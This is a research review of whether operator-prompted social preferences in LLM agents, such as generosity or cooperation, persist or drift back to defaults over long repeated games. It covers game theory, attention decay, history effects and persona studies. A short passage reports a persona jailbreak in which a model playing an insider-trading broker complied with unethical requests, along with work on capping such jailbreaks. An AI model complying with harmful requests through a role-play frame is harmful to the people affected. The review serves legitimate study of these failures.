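# Do prompted social preferences last? Drift and reversion in long interactions between AI agents

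## Prompted social preferences and how their loss is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to act over many steps on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating, buying, or dividing resources. A language model works by continuing the text it receives, so the operator (the company or person who deploys the agent) steers it mainly through written instructions. Instructions meant to apply throughout go in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and normally takes priority over anything later in it. There, an operator might tell the agent to treat trading partners fairly, to be generous to them, or to look after only its own side's money.

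In economics, a social preference is the weight that someone's choices give to other people's payoffs, fairness or reciprocity, in addition to their own payoff. A prompted disposition is a social preference that comes from an instruction rather than from the model's training. The model's default is what it does in the same situation without the instruction. An agent may read its instruction once, at the start, and then act many hundreds of times. The question is whether the disposition lasts until the end or the agent returns to its default.

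### How the instruction reaches the model

A model keeps no memory of its instruction from one step to the next. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default. The developer's program adds each reply to the record and sends the entire conversation with the next request, with the system prompt in a separate field from the user's and the assistant's messages. (A beta option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while, so that later requests need only the new messages.) In round 20 of a game, the model therefore generates its answer from the system prompt, the rules and the history of the previous nineteen rounds. Its only information about having been generous in round 3 comes from that history.

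The instruction normally stays in the input, but the amount of text between it and the decision grows. Theories of attention decay start from this growth. The record of past rounds is text, so an experimenter can edit it. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model. An experimenter can therefore give an agent an invented past, or show it only the last ten rounds. The number of past rounds shown is the history length.

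Game experiments often put all this in a single message. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), each round's prompt contains the rules, a persona line, and then the outcomes of up to thirty recent rounds, so even late in the game only about thirty short lines separate the persona from the question. An agent that has negotiated by message for thirty rounds has far more text between the two. A persona's persistence in the shorter format is therefore weaker evidence than one might assume from the number of rounds.

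### Three games

The dictator game is the simplest test of social preferences. One player receives a sum, such as 100, and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. Since the recipient cannot reward or punish the giver, a gift is hard to explain as strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In the repeated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

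A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Every player puts some of their tokens into a common pot, the experimenter enlarges the pot, and all players share it equally. If there are two players and the pot grows by half, each contributed token returns 0.75 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.25 tokens but the pair gains 0.5 in total.

### A weight on the other player's payoff

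A simple way to write a social preference is

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff.

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 cares about the other player's payoff as much as its own, and one with a negative w is spiteful. In the public goods example, contributing a token lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.25 but adds 0.75w to its utility, so it contributes once w passes 1/3. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a cooperator, cooperation is worth 3 + 3w and defection is worth 5, so the agent cooperates once w passes 2/3.

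Suppose a model's default is w = 0.2, and it defects. An operator who writes "value your partner's earnings as much as your own" might move w to 1, and the agent cooperates. An operator who writes "maximise your own earnings" might move w to 0, but the agent's choice stays the same because it defects at both 0 and 0.2. Fading can also go unnoticed, since w could fall from 1 to 0.7 without changing a single move against a cooperator. A slight further fall would then end cooperation suddenly.

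Against a defector the threshold is lower. Cooperation is worth 5w and defection 1 + w, so the agent cooperates when w is above 1/4. An agent with w = 1/2 would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators. Most reciprocators do the opposite, so the formula needs another term for reciprocity. It also needs a term for fairness, because a dictator with this utility gives nothing when w is below 1, gives everything when w is above 1, and never strictly prefers an even split. Subtracting a penalty e for each unit of difference between the two payoffs can make an even split the best choice. For w below 1, this happens whenever 2e is larger than 1 − w.

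Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted a utility function of this richer kind to the choices of three models. Its altruism parameter is the share of payoff weight given to the partner, so 0 is pure self-interest and one half corresponds to w = 1. They described the intended preferences to the models in ordinary words, then estimated the parameter from the models' choices. The estimated share averaged 0.05 when the prompt called for 0 and 0.93 when it called for 1. Prompts can evidently change the weight a great deal, at least in games of one to five rounds.

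A small contribution may come from a low weight on others (w), short-sighted planning or a habit of repeating the last action, so Abels and colleagues had to estimate all three together. The repetition habit matters most for persistence, because an agent that copies its own previous move will look as if it has a very durable disposition.

### Defaults, and the prompts that move them

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) ran the dictator game on eight models under eight system prompts, of which one was empty, three were very short, and four were long prompts from commercial chatbots. It used ten neutral wordings of the task and ran each ten times, because trivial differences in phrasing can change a model's answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave away more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Most models' allocations centred on an even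 split, whereas human dictators give away about 28% on average.

The short system prompts changed little. DeepSeek's long prompt shifted several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, towards larger gifts, while Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to the even split throughout. None of the eight prompts asked for generosity or selfishness, so the experiment does not test a prompted disposition. It does show that models have a default social preference without being instructed to have one, and that a prompt with no stated social aim can shift this default in one model and not in another. The default therefore has to be defined as the behaviour of the same model given the same prompt without the disposition instruction.

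Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the instruction itself in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" and changed nothing else. Without a persona, the model gave away 46.4% of the money. The word "selfish" cut this to 22.1%, while "generous" raised it only to 49.1%, because the default was already close to an even split. An operator who asks this model to be generous and sees generous behaviour many rounds later has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the prompt persists.

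Defaults also depend on the task. With no persona, the three models that Abels and colleagues tested gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in one-off allocation questions, and almost none in the games. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a standard psychological test of how much a person weighs others' outcomes. The models' unprompted scores changed with the wording and order of the options, and did not predict play in a game where two players take turns either passing a growing sum to each other or stopping the game to take the larger share. But when the researchers put a human participant's test answers into the system prompt as the model's own, more prosocial answers generally made the model less likely to stop the game. Measuring a return to the default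 therefore requires measuring that default in the same game.

### Why choices and not words

The ultimatum game shows a problem with asking the agent about its values every few rounds or reading its explanations, although either would be easier. The game is a dictator game with a veto, in which a proposer offers a split and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it.

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models personality descriptions at five levels, from someone who puts fairness above personal gain to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. Proposers chose between splitting €40 evenly and keeping €32 for themselves. Their fair offers fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish. Responders, who were all offered €8, showed no steady trend, accepting 69% of the time at the least selfish level, 92%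 in the middle and 75% at the most selfish. But the vocabulary of both responders and proposers shifted steadily across the levels, and the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%.

Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as compliance in language without a matching change in motivation, which may be too strong. For a responder, accepting is worth 8 + 32w and rejecting is worth nothing, so both selfish and generous agents accept. Only spite or a desire to punish greedy offers favours rejection, so a prompt that shifts w has little room to change the choice. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions to spell out what each personality implied for the responder's payoffs, choices did change in the five models they retested.

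Despite this objection, a test of persistence still has to record what the agent gives, contributes or accepts. An agent's talk about fairness can change by eighty points while its decisions show no consistent shift. In a long interaction, the opposite could happen, and an agent could still talk about fairness in round 40 while its offers shrink. Economists separate stated from revealed preferences for this reason, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models.

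### Drift, reversion, adaptation and the end of the game

Drift is a change in behaviour over an interaction that neither the prompted disposition nor the incentives explain. Reversion is drift towards the default. For example, a dictator prompted to be selfish is reverting if its gifts rise from 10 towards its default of 50. If its gifts fell to 0 instead, it would be drifting away from the default, and it would be wrong to say that the prompt had worn off.

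Adaptation is a change in behavior that the disposition itself prescribes. An agent told to cooperate with those who cooperate should stop cooperating when paired with a cheat. Some models behave this way without instruction. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its cooperation with a hostile partner would therefore fall sharply after the first round, even though its disposition had not weakened.

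Even a fully selfish agent can have good reason to cooperate in a repeated game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who answers any defection by defecting forever, such an agent does at least as well by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. This reason disappears once the players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, a selfish player defects in round ten because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both players can foresee this, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

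Affonso announced ten rounds and gave no disposition prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 99% to 57%. Part of Claude's decline is probably reciprocity, since the newest models played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. If the prompt had included a "be cooperative" line, either decline could have been mistaken for the instruction losing its effect. Deleting the final round from the data may not fix this, because merely mentioning an end seems able to lower cooperation throughout the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, yet showed no sign of reasoning backwards from the last round.

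Game theory's predictions change when players don't know when a game will end, and researchers can overlook this. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared cooperation in a fifteen-round game with what backward induction predicts. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the prompts did not tell the models how long the game would last. Cooperation in that game stayed around 90% through round fifteen.

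### The retained gap

To put a number on persistence, compare the prompted agent with an unprompted copy at every round. Let P(t) be the prompted agent's behaviour in round t and D(t) the default run's. The retained gap is

R(t) = (P(t) − D(t)) / (P(1) − D(1)),

the difference that remains as a share of the difference at the start. A value of 1 means the prompt separates the two runs as much as it did in round one, and 0 means the runs have met. The measure is an illustration and not an established statistic, and the numbers in the two cases below are invented.

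For example, an agent might give 50 by default in every round of a twenty-round dictator game. With a selfish prompt, it might give 10 in round 1, but 30 by round 20. The gap between the prompted and default gifts has then shrunk from 40 to 20, which is plain reversion with half the gap remaining.

The measure would also be one half if the prompted agent gave 10 in every round, as instructed, while the default run fell from 50 to 30. The gap would still shrink from 40 to 20, even though the prompted agent never changed.

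| Case | Default gift, round 1 | Default gift, round 20 | Prompted gift, round 1 | Prompted gift, round 20 | Retained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fades | 50 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Default moves | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

A moving default is a realistic concern because behavior changed a great deal in Affonso's unprompted runs. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also indicates that cooperation can depend on how much history the agent sees. Publishing both curves next to the ratio solves this problem. In the table, the curves distinguish the two rows because the prompted gift rises by 20 in one and does not rise in the other.

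The ratio also becomes unreliable when the starting gap is small. Zhang and colleagues found that the word "selfish" produced a gap of 24.3 points and the word "generous" a gap of 2.7. If sampling noise shifts the later gap by one point, the ratio changes by about 4 percentage points for "selfish" and 37 for "generous". Persistence is therefore easiest to measure for dispositions that go against the model's default, which may not be the ones operators most often want.

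### What a clean test needs

A clean test starts with a comparison run that omits the prompt but uses the same game, number of rounds and history length. A single default measurement from round one is not enough to distinguish between the two rows of the table. The runs should also match in smaller details of presentation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the persona format, instruction framing and memory format separately, with thirty simulations for each variant.

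The agent's partners should be scripted, meaning that they follow a fixed rule. When two language models play each other, either can change first and influence the other, and it is hard to tell from the record which one's disposition changed first. Scripts vary in how much they hold constant. A partner that always cooperates makes the same moves whether or not the agent was prompted. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move, so its moves can differ between the prompted and unprompted runs from round two onwards.

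The game must have many rounds, and the agent must not know which one is the last. Telling the agent only the chance of another round hides the last round, but the game can still be short. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* gives a 70% chance of another round. A game that actually followed that rule would last 3.3 rounds on average and reach round 20 about once in 900 attempts. At 95%, more than a third of games would reach round 20. The experimenter can also fix the number of rounds and not tell the agent.

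Finally, the experimenter has to measure behaviour at each round, because the average over a twenty-round game would be the same for an agent that obeys fully for ten rounds and then stops as for one that half obeys throughout.

Most of these parts already exist, but in different experiments. Abels and colleagues used a no-persona control, scripted partners and precisely specified dispositions, but ran at most five rounds. Affonso reported round-by-round curves and used scripted partners, but announced when the game would end and did not run the planned personality prompts at scale. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes close on the remaining points. In its game, the model plays fixed opponents for thirty rounds without knowing the length, and sees a constant window of the ten most recent rounds. Running that game with a disposition prompt in half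 the runs and none in the other half would produce both curves needed to calculate the retained gap.

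## Theories of why a prompt loses influence

A prompted disposition may fade even though its instruction stays in the input, and researchers have offered several explanations. The model may give the instruction less attention as other text accumulates. Its behavior may drift from the instruction only until opposing forces balance. Earlier moves in the interaction may serve as examples for the model to continue. Or training may have given the model a default character that it tends to return to.

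Nearly all the experiments behind these ideas used conversation, rewriting or arithmetic. What they imply for generosity or cooperation is therefore an extrapolation.

### Attention decay

To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a language model combines information from the tokens before it. It does this in many parallel units known as attention heads. Each head gives every available token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

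a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t)).

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write π(t) for the total weight on the system prompt's tokens. They propose that a fall in π(t) contributes to the instruction losing influence.

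Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens and an attention head weights all tokens equally. If each round adds 300 tokens of negotiation, the prompt's share of the head's attention after eight rounds is 200/2,600, or about 8%. If each round adds only a 15-token record of the moves, the share is still about 63%.

| Invented case | After 1 round | After 8 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens a round, equal weights | 40% | 8% | 1% |
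| 300 tokens a round, prompt tokens weighted tenfold | 87% | 45% | 12% |
| 15 tokens a round, equal weights | 93% | 63% | 21% |
| 15 tokens a round, only the last ten rounds shown | 93% | 63% | 57% |

Real attention heads weight tokens unequally, and the second row shows how much this matters. The example also assumes a single head, but a model has hundreds that behave differently. It also ignores that later tokens can carry the instruction forward, because the model wrote its earlier replies with the prompt in its context. A 1% share of attention might be enough for an instruction as short as "be generous".

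Li and colleagues tracked π(t) in one head of Llama 2 7B over twelve conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns, unlike the smooth decline in the table. They explain this geometrically. A model represents tokens as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the prompt's tokens occupy a narrow cone of it. In a simplified transformer (the type of network behind these models), they proved that the model's own tokens stay close to that cone. Tokens from another speaker can fall outside the cone and widen it. If this carries over to games, long messages from a partner should weaken a prompted disposition more than the agent's own reasoning of equal length.

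Li and colleagues measured behaviour by having two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might be "Always reply in French" and the other an instruction to be joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that estimates the probability that a text is French. They averaged the scores across 200 random pairings from a set of 100 prompts. Llama 2 70B Chat drifted significantly from its instruction within the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5's score fell by 10%. The Llama agent also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages.

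If the problem is too small a share, an obvious remedy is to enlarge it. The method that Li and colleagues call split-softmax does this inside every head. It replaces each weight a_j with

- a_j × π^k / π for tokens in the system prompt,
- a_j × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π) for all other tokens,

where k is a number between 0 and 1. The weights still sum to one, and the prompt's share becomes π^k. With π = 0.08 and k = 0.5, the share rises to 0.28. With k = 1 nothing changes.

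They compared split-softmax with two alternatives on Llama 2 70B Chat. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages, and the other runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam. For the same drop in score, the agent followed its instruction at least as closely with split-softmax as with the alternatives.

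This is weaker support for attention decay than it may seem, because extra weight on an instruction should make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift. The timing also doesn't quite fit. Split-softmax enlarges a small share of attention by a larger factor, so it might be expected to help most late in a conversation, but it did best in the early turns, and repeating the prompt did better in the later ones. Li and colleagues say their attention measurements show only that the two declines occur together. More than two years later, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still calls attention decay a hypothesis.

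This theory predicts that a prompted disposition will weaken as text accumulates, quickly in wordy negotiations and slowly in games with terse records. If the agent sees only a fixed number of recent rounds, the decline should stop once that window is full.

### A plateau instead of a steady decline

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, questioned the assumption that drift keeps accumulating. They gave a tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities that each assigned to possible next tokens. The gap between the two sets of probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is D. It changes from turn to turn according to

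D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation of limited size, and δ is the effect of a reminder. g acts as a restoring force if it is positive when D is small and negative when D is large.

In an invented example with g(D) = 2 − 0.5D and no noise, D starts at 0, rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4, where g is zero. With noise, D keeps fluctuating around 4. A single reminder with δ = 2 lowers D from 4 to 2, but it climbs back to 3 and then 3.5 in the following turns. A weaker reminder with δ = 0.5, repeated every turn, lowers the plateau itself from 4 to 3. On this account, a single reinjection of the system prompt (inserting it again during the interaction) helps for a few rounds, while regular reinjection brings a lasting improvement.

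Dongre and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words. The user made increasingly insistent requests that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing, and its running average settled near 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B version. The second setting was τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, in which the tested models played shop or airline customers with fixed goals. Divergence again stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another model scored faithfulness to the customer's goal on a five-point scale, and average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 with the reminders.

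The evidence against runaway drift over these short conversations is reasonably good, but the evidence for a restoring force is much weaker. Dongre and colleagues plotted the change in D against its current value and treated a downward slope as a sign of this force. But if D were drawn independently each turn around a fixed average, a high value would usually precede a lower one, and the slope would be −1 even without a restoring force. Four of their six estimated slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25.

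Taken literally, the steepest slope (−2.44, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders) means that each deviation from the equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the equation has no stable plateau. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated equilibrium in these fits rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the accompanying discussion describes a consistent fall.

A flat line also does not show where the agent has settled. The retained gap could level off at 0.8, or at zero, which would mean the agent is fully back at its default. D cannot distinguish these cases because it measures distance from GPT-4.1, and two models differ in vocabulary and style from the first turn. For a dictator who gives 10 when prompted and 50 by default, the equilibrium account predicts that the gift might rise to 25 and stay there, but it does not explain why the gift would settle at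 25 rather than another amount.

### The history as evidence

Language models first learn to predict how a text continues. If the record shows an agent defecting in rounds 5 to 12, another defection is the more likely continuation, regardless of the system prompt. On this view, the content of the history matters, and its length matters only because more rounds contain more examples.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this into a formula. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it is playing a certain persona or that it is not. After N examples of the persona's behaviour,

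log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α).

The term b sets the starting odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and an α between 0 and 1 makes each further example count for less. To test the formula, they filled the input of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 questions and answers in which the assistant appeared to have answered like, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath. They also varied the starting odds by activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answers.

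One can extend this to a system prompt by supposing that an instruction to cooperate sets the starting odds. Say the odds are about 20 to 1 against behaving as a defector, so b = −3, and let γ and α both be 0.5. The probability of defector-like behaviour is then 5% with an empty record and 12% after four recorded defections. It rises to 27% after 16, 50% after 36 and 73% after 64. A firmer instruction with b = −4 would move the halfway point from 36 defections to 64. (The numbers are invented.)

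Under this theory, an agent's history can also protect a prompted disposition. If the agent obeys its instruction for twenty rounds, those twenty examples of obedience should make it more likely to obey in the next. The record weakens the prompt's influence only when it includes contrary moves, which can arise by chance, come from the partner, or be inserted by an experimenter. Under simple attention decay, by contrast, twenty rounds of obedience dilute the prompt as much as any other text of that length.

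Experimenters can separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content by editing the conversation history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, they named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

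Both the length of the record and the errors in it reduced accuracy. Even with a flawless record, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect given a flawless record but still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

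Many current agents reason before they act, but whether this protects their social preferences from self-conditioning is an open question. A model that reasons can recompute a sum and ignore an earlier mistake, but a dictator game has no sum to check, and a record of small gifts is wrong only by the standard in the prompt. An experimenter could test whether reasoning helps by replacing the visible history with cooperative records.

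Imitation also appears in tasks with more varied actions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that as the history grew, models put more attention on their own earlier replies and less on the system prompt. Much of the attention on earlier replies went to matching positions (the fifth word of a new reply drew on words around the fifth of an old one), which is what copying would look like. Across eight tasks, including mazes and online shopping, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the researchers cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds. Attention on the system prompt also rose after such cuts, so the improvement is consistent with attention decay as well as imitation.

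A partner's behaviour can have a similar effect, as it seems to have had on the Llama agent that took up its partner's instruction. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for twenty turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a style characteristic of that model. When different models debated, they moved towards each other, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The study measured style and stance, and the models had no payoffs at stake.

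In a repeated game, an agent that shifts towards its partner's behaviour may be adapting rather than drifting. But if the agent was told to cooperate whatever its partner does, defecting in response to the partner goes against the prompt. Unconditional instructions are therefore the better test of whether the history of play has outweighed the prompt.

### The default persona as a point of attraction

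The characteristic endpoints of same-model debates hint at an influence other than the prompt or the partner. Developers train chat models to play a helpful AI assistant, and a model might drift back to this character from any other role.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

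1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. Another model judged whether each response was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't.
4. They averaged the activations over each role's remaining responses, which gave a vector for the role.
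5. They did the same for 1,200 responses with a neutral prompt or none, which gave a vector for the default Assistant.
6. They subtracted the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles from the Assistant's vector.

The subtraction gives the Assistant Axis. It points in nearly the same direction as the main dimension on which the roles differ, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default Assistant sits close to the consultants' end. Projecting a new response onto the axis gives a single number for how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

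Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to fifteen turns between each model and a simulated user, without a system prompt, to see what changes this number. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations about emotional troubles, or about the model's own possible consciousness, moved them far from it. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. This fits a model that responds to the latest message better than a steady pull towards one point.

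These movements are also the opposite of reversion, since the models started at their default and left it. The evidence for a return comes from a single case study. In the first message, a user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The projection returned to the Assistant's normal range, after which the model refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". One conversation can't establish a general tendency. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tests for a return to the default on a much larger scale, with sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns.

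Even familiar work may not keep a model in its default behaviour indefinitely. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer coding sessions and 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted from the Assistant's usual manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. However, the models were continuing another system's transcripts, so they may have imitated its style.

The attraction account predicts that a prompted disposition will drift towards the model's default in that particular game. A Llama dictator prompted to be selfish should become more generous, since its default in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues was to give away 46%. A player prompted to be generous in the games that Abels and colleagues used should become more selfish, because their models gave the partner's payoff almost no weight by default. The pull should be strongest when the agent's work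 resembles ordinary assistance, as when an agent prompted to negotiate ruthlessly spends most of its time explaining invoices.

The axis is a poor measure of such changes because it separates the Assistant from other characters. An assistant that bargains hard could have the same projection on it as one that gives money away.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character, with a method they call activation capping. In selected layers of the network, it changes the activations h to

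h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. (These are prompts that ask the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request.) Performance on four tests of general ability did not suffer.

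Capping preserves the model's default disposition, so it does not suit an operator whose prompt asks for a different one. In the insider trading case, the capped model still accepted the broker's role but steered the user to legal alternatives or refused. To preserve a prompted disposition by capping, one would have to find the direction that corresponds to it and cap along that direction.

### Telling the accounts apart

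| Account | Course over the rounds | Role of the history's content | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | Decline as text accumulates, fastest at first | Small | Towards the default |
| Equilibrium | Levels off, and recovers its level after a single reminder | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| History as evidence | Can hold, strengthen or switch | Decisive | Towards the behaviour on record |
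| Default persona | Return during ordinary assistance | Depends on the kind of request | Towards the default |

The change in behavior over the rounds is the easiest thing to measure, but it does little to distinguish the theories. In the equal-weights example with long messages, the prompt's share falls by 32 percentage points between rounds 1 and 8, and by less than 7 over the next 42 rounds. With some noise, the later part of that curve would look like a plateau. A sudden switch from cooperation to defection is not specific to the evidence account either, since a smoothly declining weight on the partner's payoff can also produce one in the prisoner's dilemma. Graded choices, such as the size of a gift, show the change over time more accurately.

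Drift toward a model's default is also only limited evidence that something attracts the model there, because a prompt that loses all its influence leaves the model at its default either way.

Edited histories would separate the accounts better. Suppose a dictator gives 10 under a selfish prompt and 50 by default, and now decides in round 20 after one of three histories of equal length: neutral text, a record of giving 10 every time, or a forged record of giving nothing. Attention decay predicts a similar rise towards 50 in all three cases. If the agent treats its history as evidence, its gift should stay near 10 after the record of tens and fall towards 0, away from the default, after the forged one.

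Distinguishing attention decay from an attractive default requires comparing conversation histories of equal length but different content. If the default persona is attractive, how-to questions should bring the agent back to it faster than questions about the agent's fictional past. If only the amount of text matters, both kinds of question should bring it back at the same rate.

These accounts are compatible, so a mixed result would not be surprising. Sinha and colleagues found separate effects of length and content in the same models. Measurements by Wan and colleagues suggest that an agent's own record may come to outweigh the prompt partly because attention to the prompt declines. The equilibrium equation does not distinguish between causes, and its term g could include all of them. For example, a selfish dictator's gift might settle at 25 because the prompt's remaining influence and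 a long record of small gifts balance the pull toward a default of 50.

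## Experiments on personas in long conversations

The longest experiments on prompted personas use ordinary conversation, where a model can play a character for a hundred rounds while a judge scores how well it stays in character. These experiments record how the model talks and describes itself far more than what it chooses, and no money is at stake. But the longest one also put the same questions to a copy of each model without a persona prompt, so it shows both how fast a persona fades and what behavior replaces it.

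### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters. The models ranged from the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The characters included the vain hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew. The system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model to stay in the role even if asked whether it was an AI. A ninth condition used no persona.

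Every version of every model then went through two kinds of dialogue, each with 102 messages from the user. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews about the character's childhood, favourite books and so on. Goal-oriented dialogues used requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the user could not drift along with the model, like a scripted partner in a game. In WildChat, a large collection of real chats with ChatGPT, 99.99% of conversations are shorter than these dialogues.

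Testing a model at round 50 with several hundred questions would normally require several hundred fifty-round dialogues. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this with a method they call dialogue conditioning. They cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full 102 rounds. They then added each test question separately to the end of each of the ten partial dialogues, so the answer to one question never became part of the history for the next. The questions covered the character's life and personality, general instructions, and requests that were either harmful or only sounded harmful.

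Another model graded most of the answers. One of the researchers regraded 250 of them by hand and agreed with 98% of its verdicts on whether the tested model had refused, but only 58% of those on how well it had followed general instructions. The results on refusals are therefore more reliable than those on instruction-following.

As the dialogues went on, the models' replies fitted the character's background and style less well and contained more remarks that broke the role. Their answers to questions about the character's life also got worse. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly.

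The persona description lost influence even though it remained in the model's input at every round. Every dialogue fit inside the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. A 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model came closest to this limit, with its longest dialogue filling 96,000 of 131,000 tokens. Gemini's longest filled 87,000 of a million. By contrast, the deployed agent in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) lapsed into its default identity when its persona prompt was missing.

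### Evidence of a return to the default

A model that loses its persona might come to resemble its unprompted copy, but it might also become incoherent or take on the user's manner. The ninth condition makes it possible to check for the first outcome.

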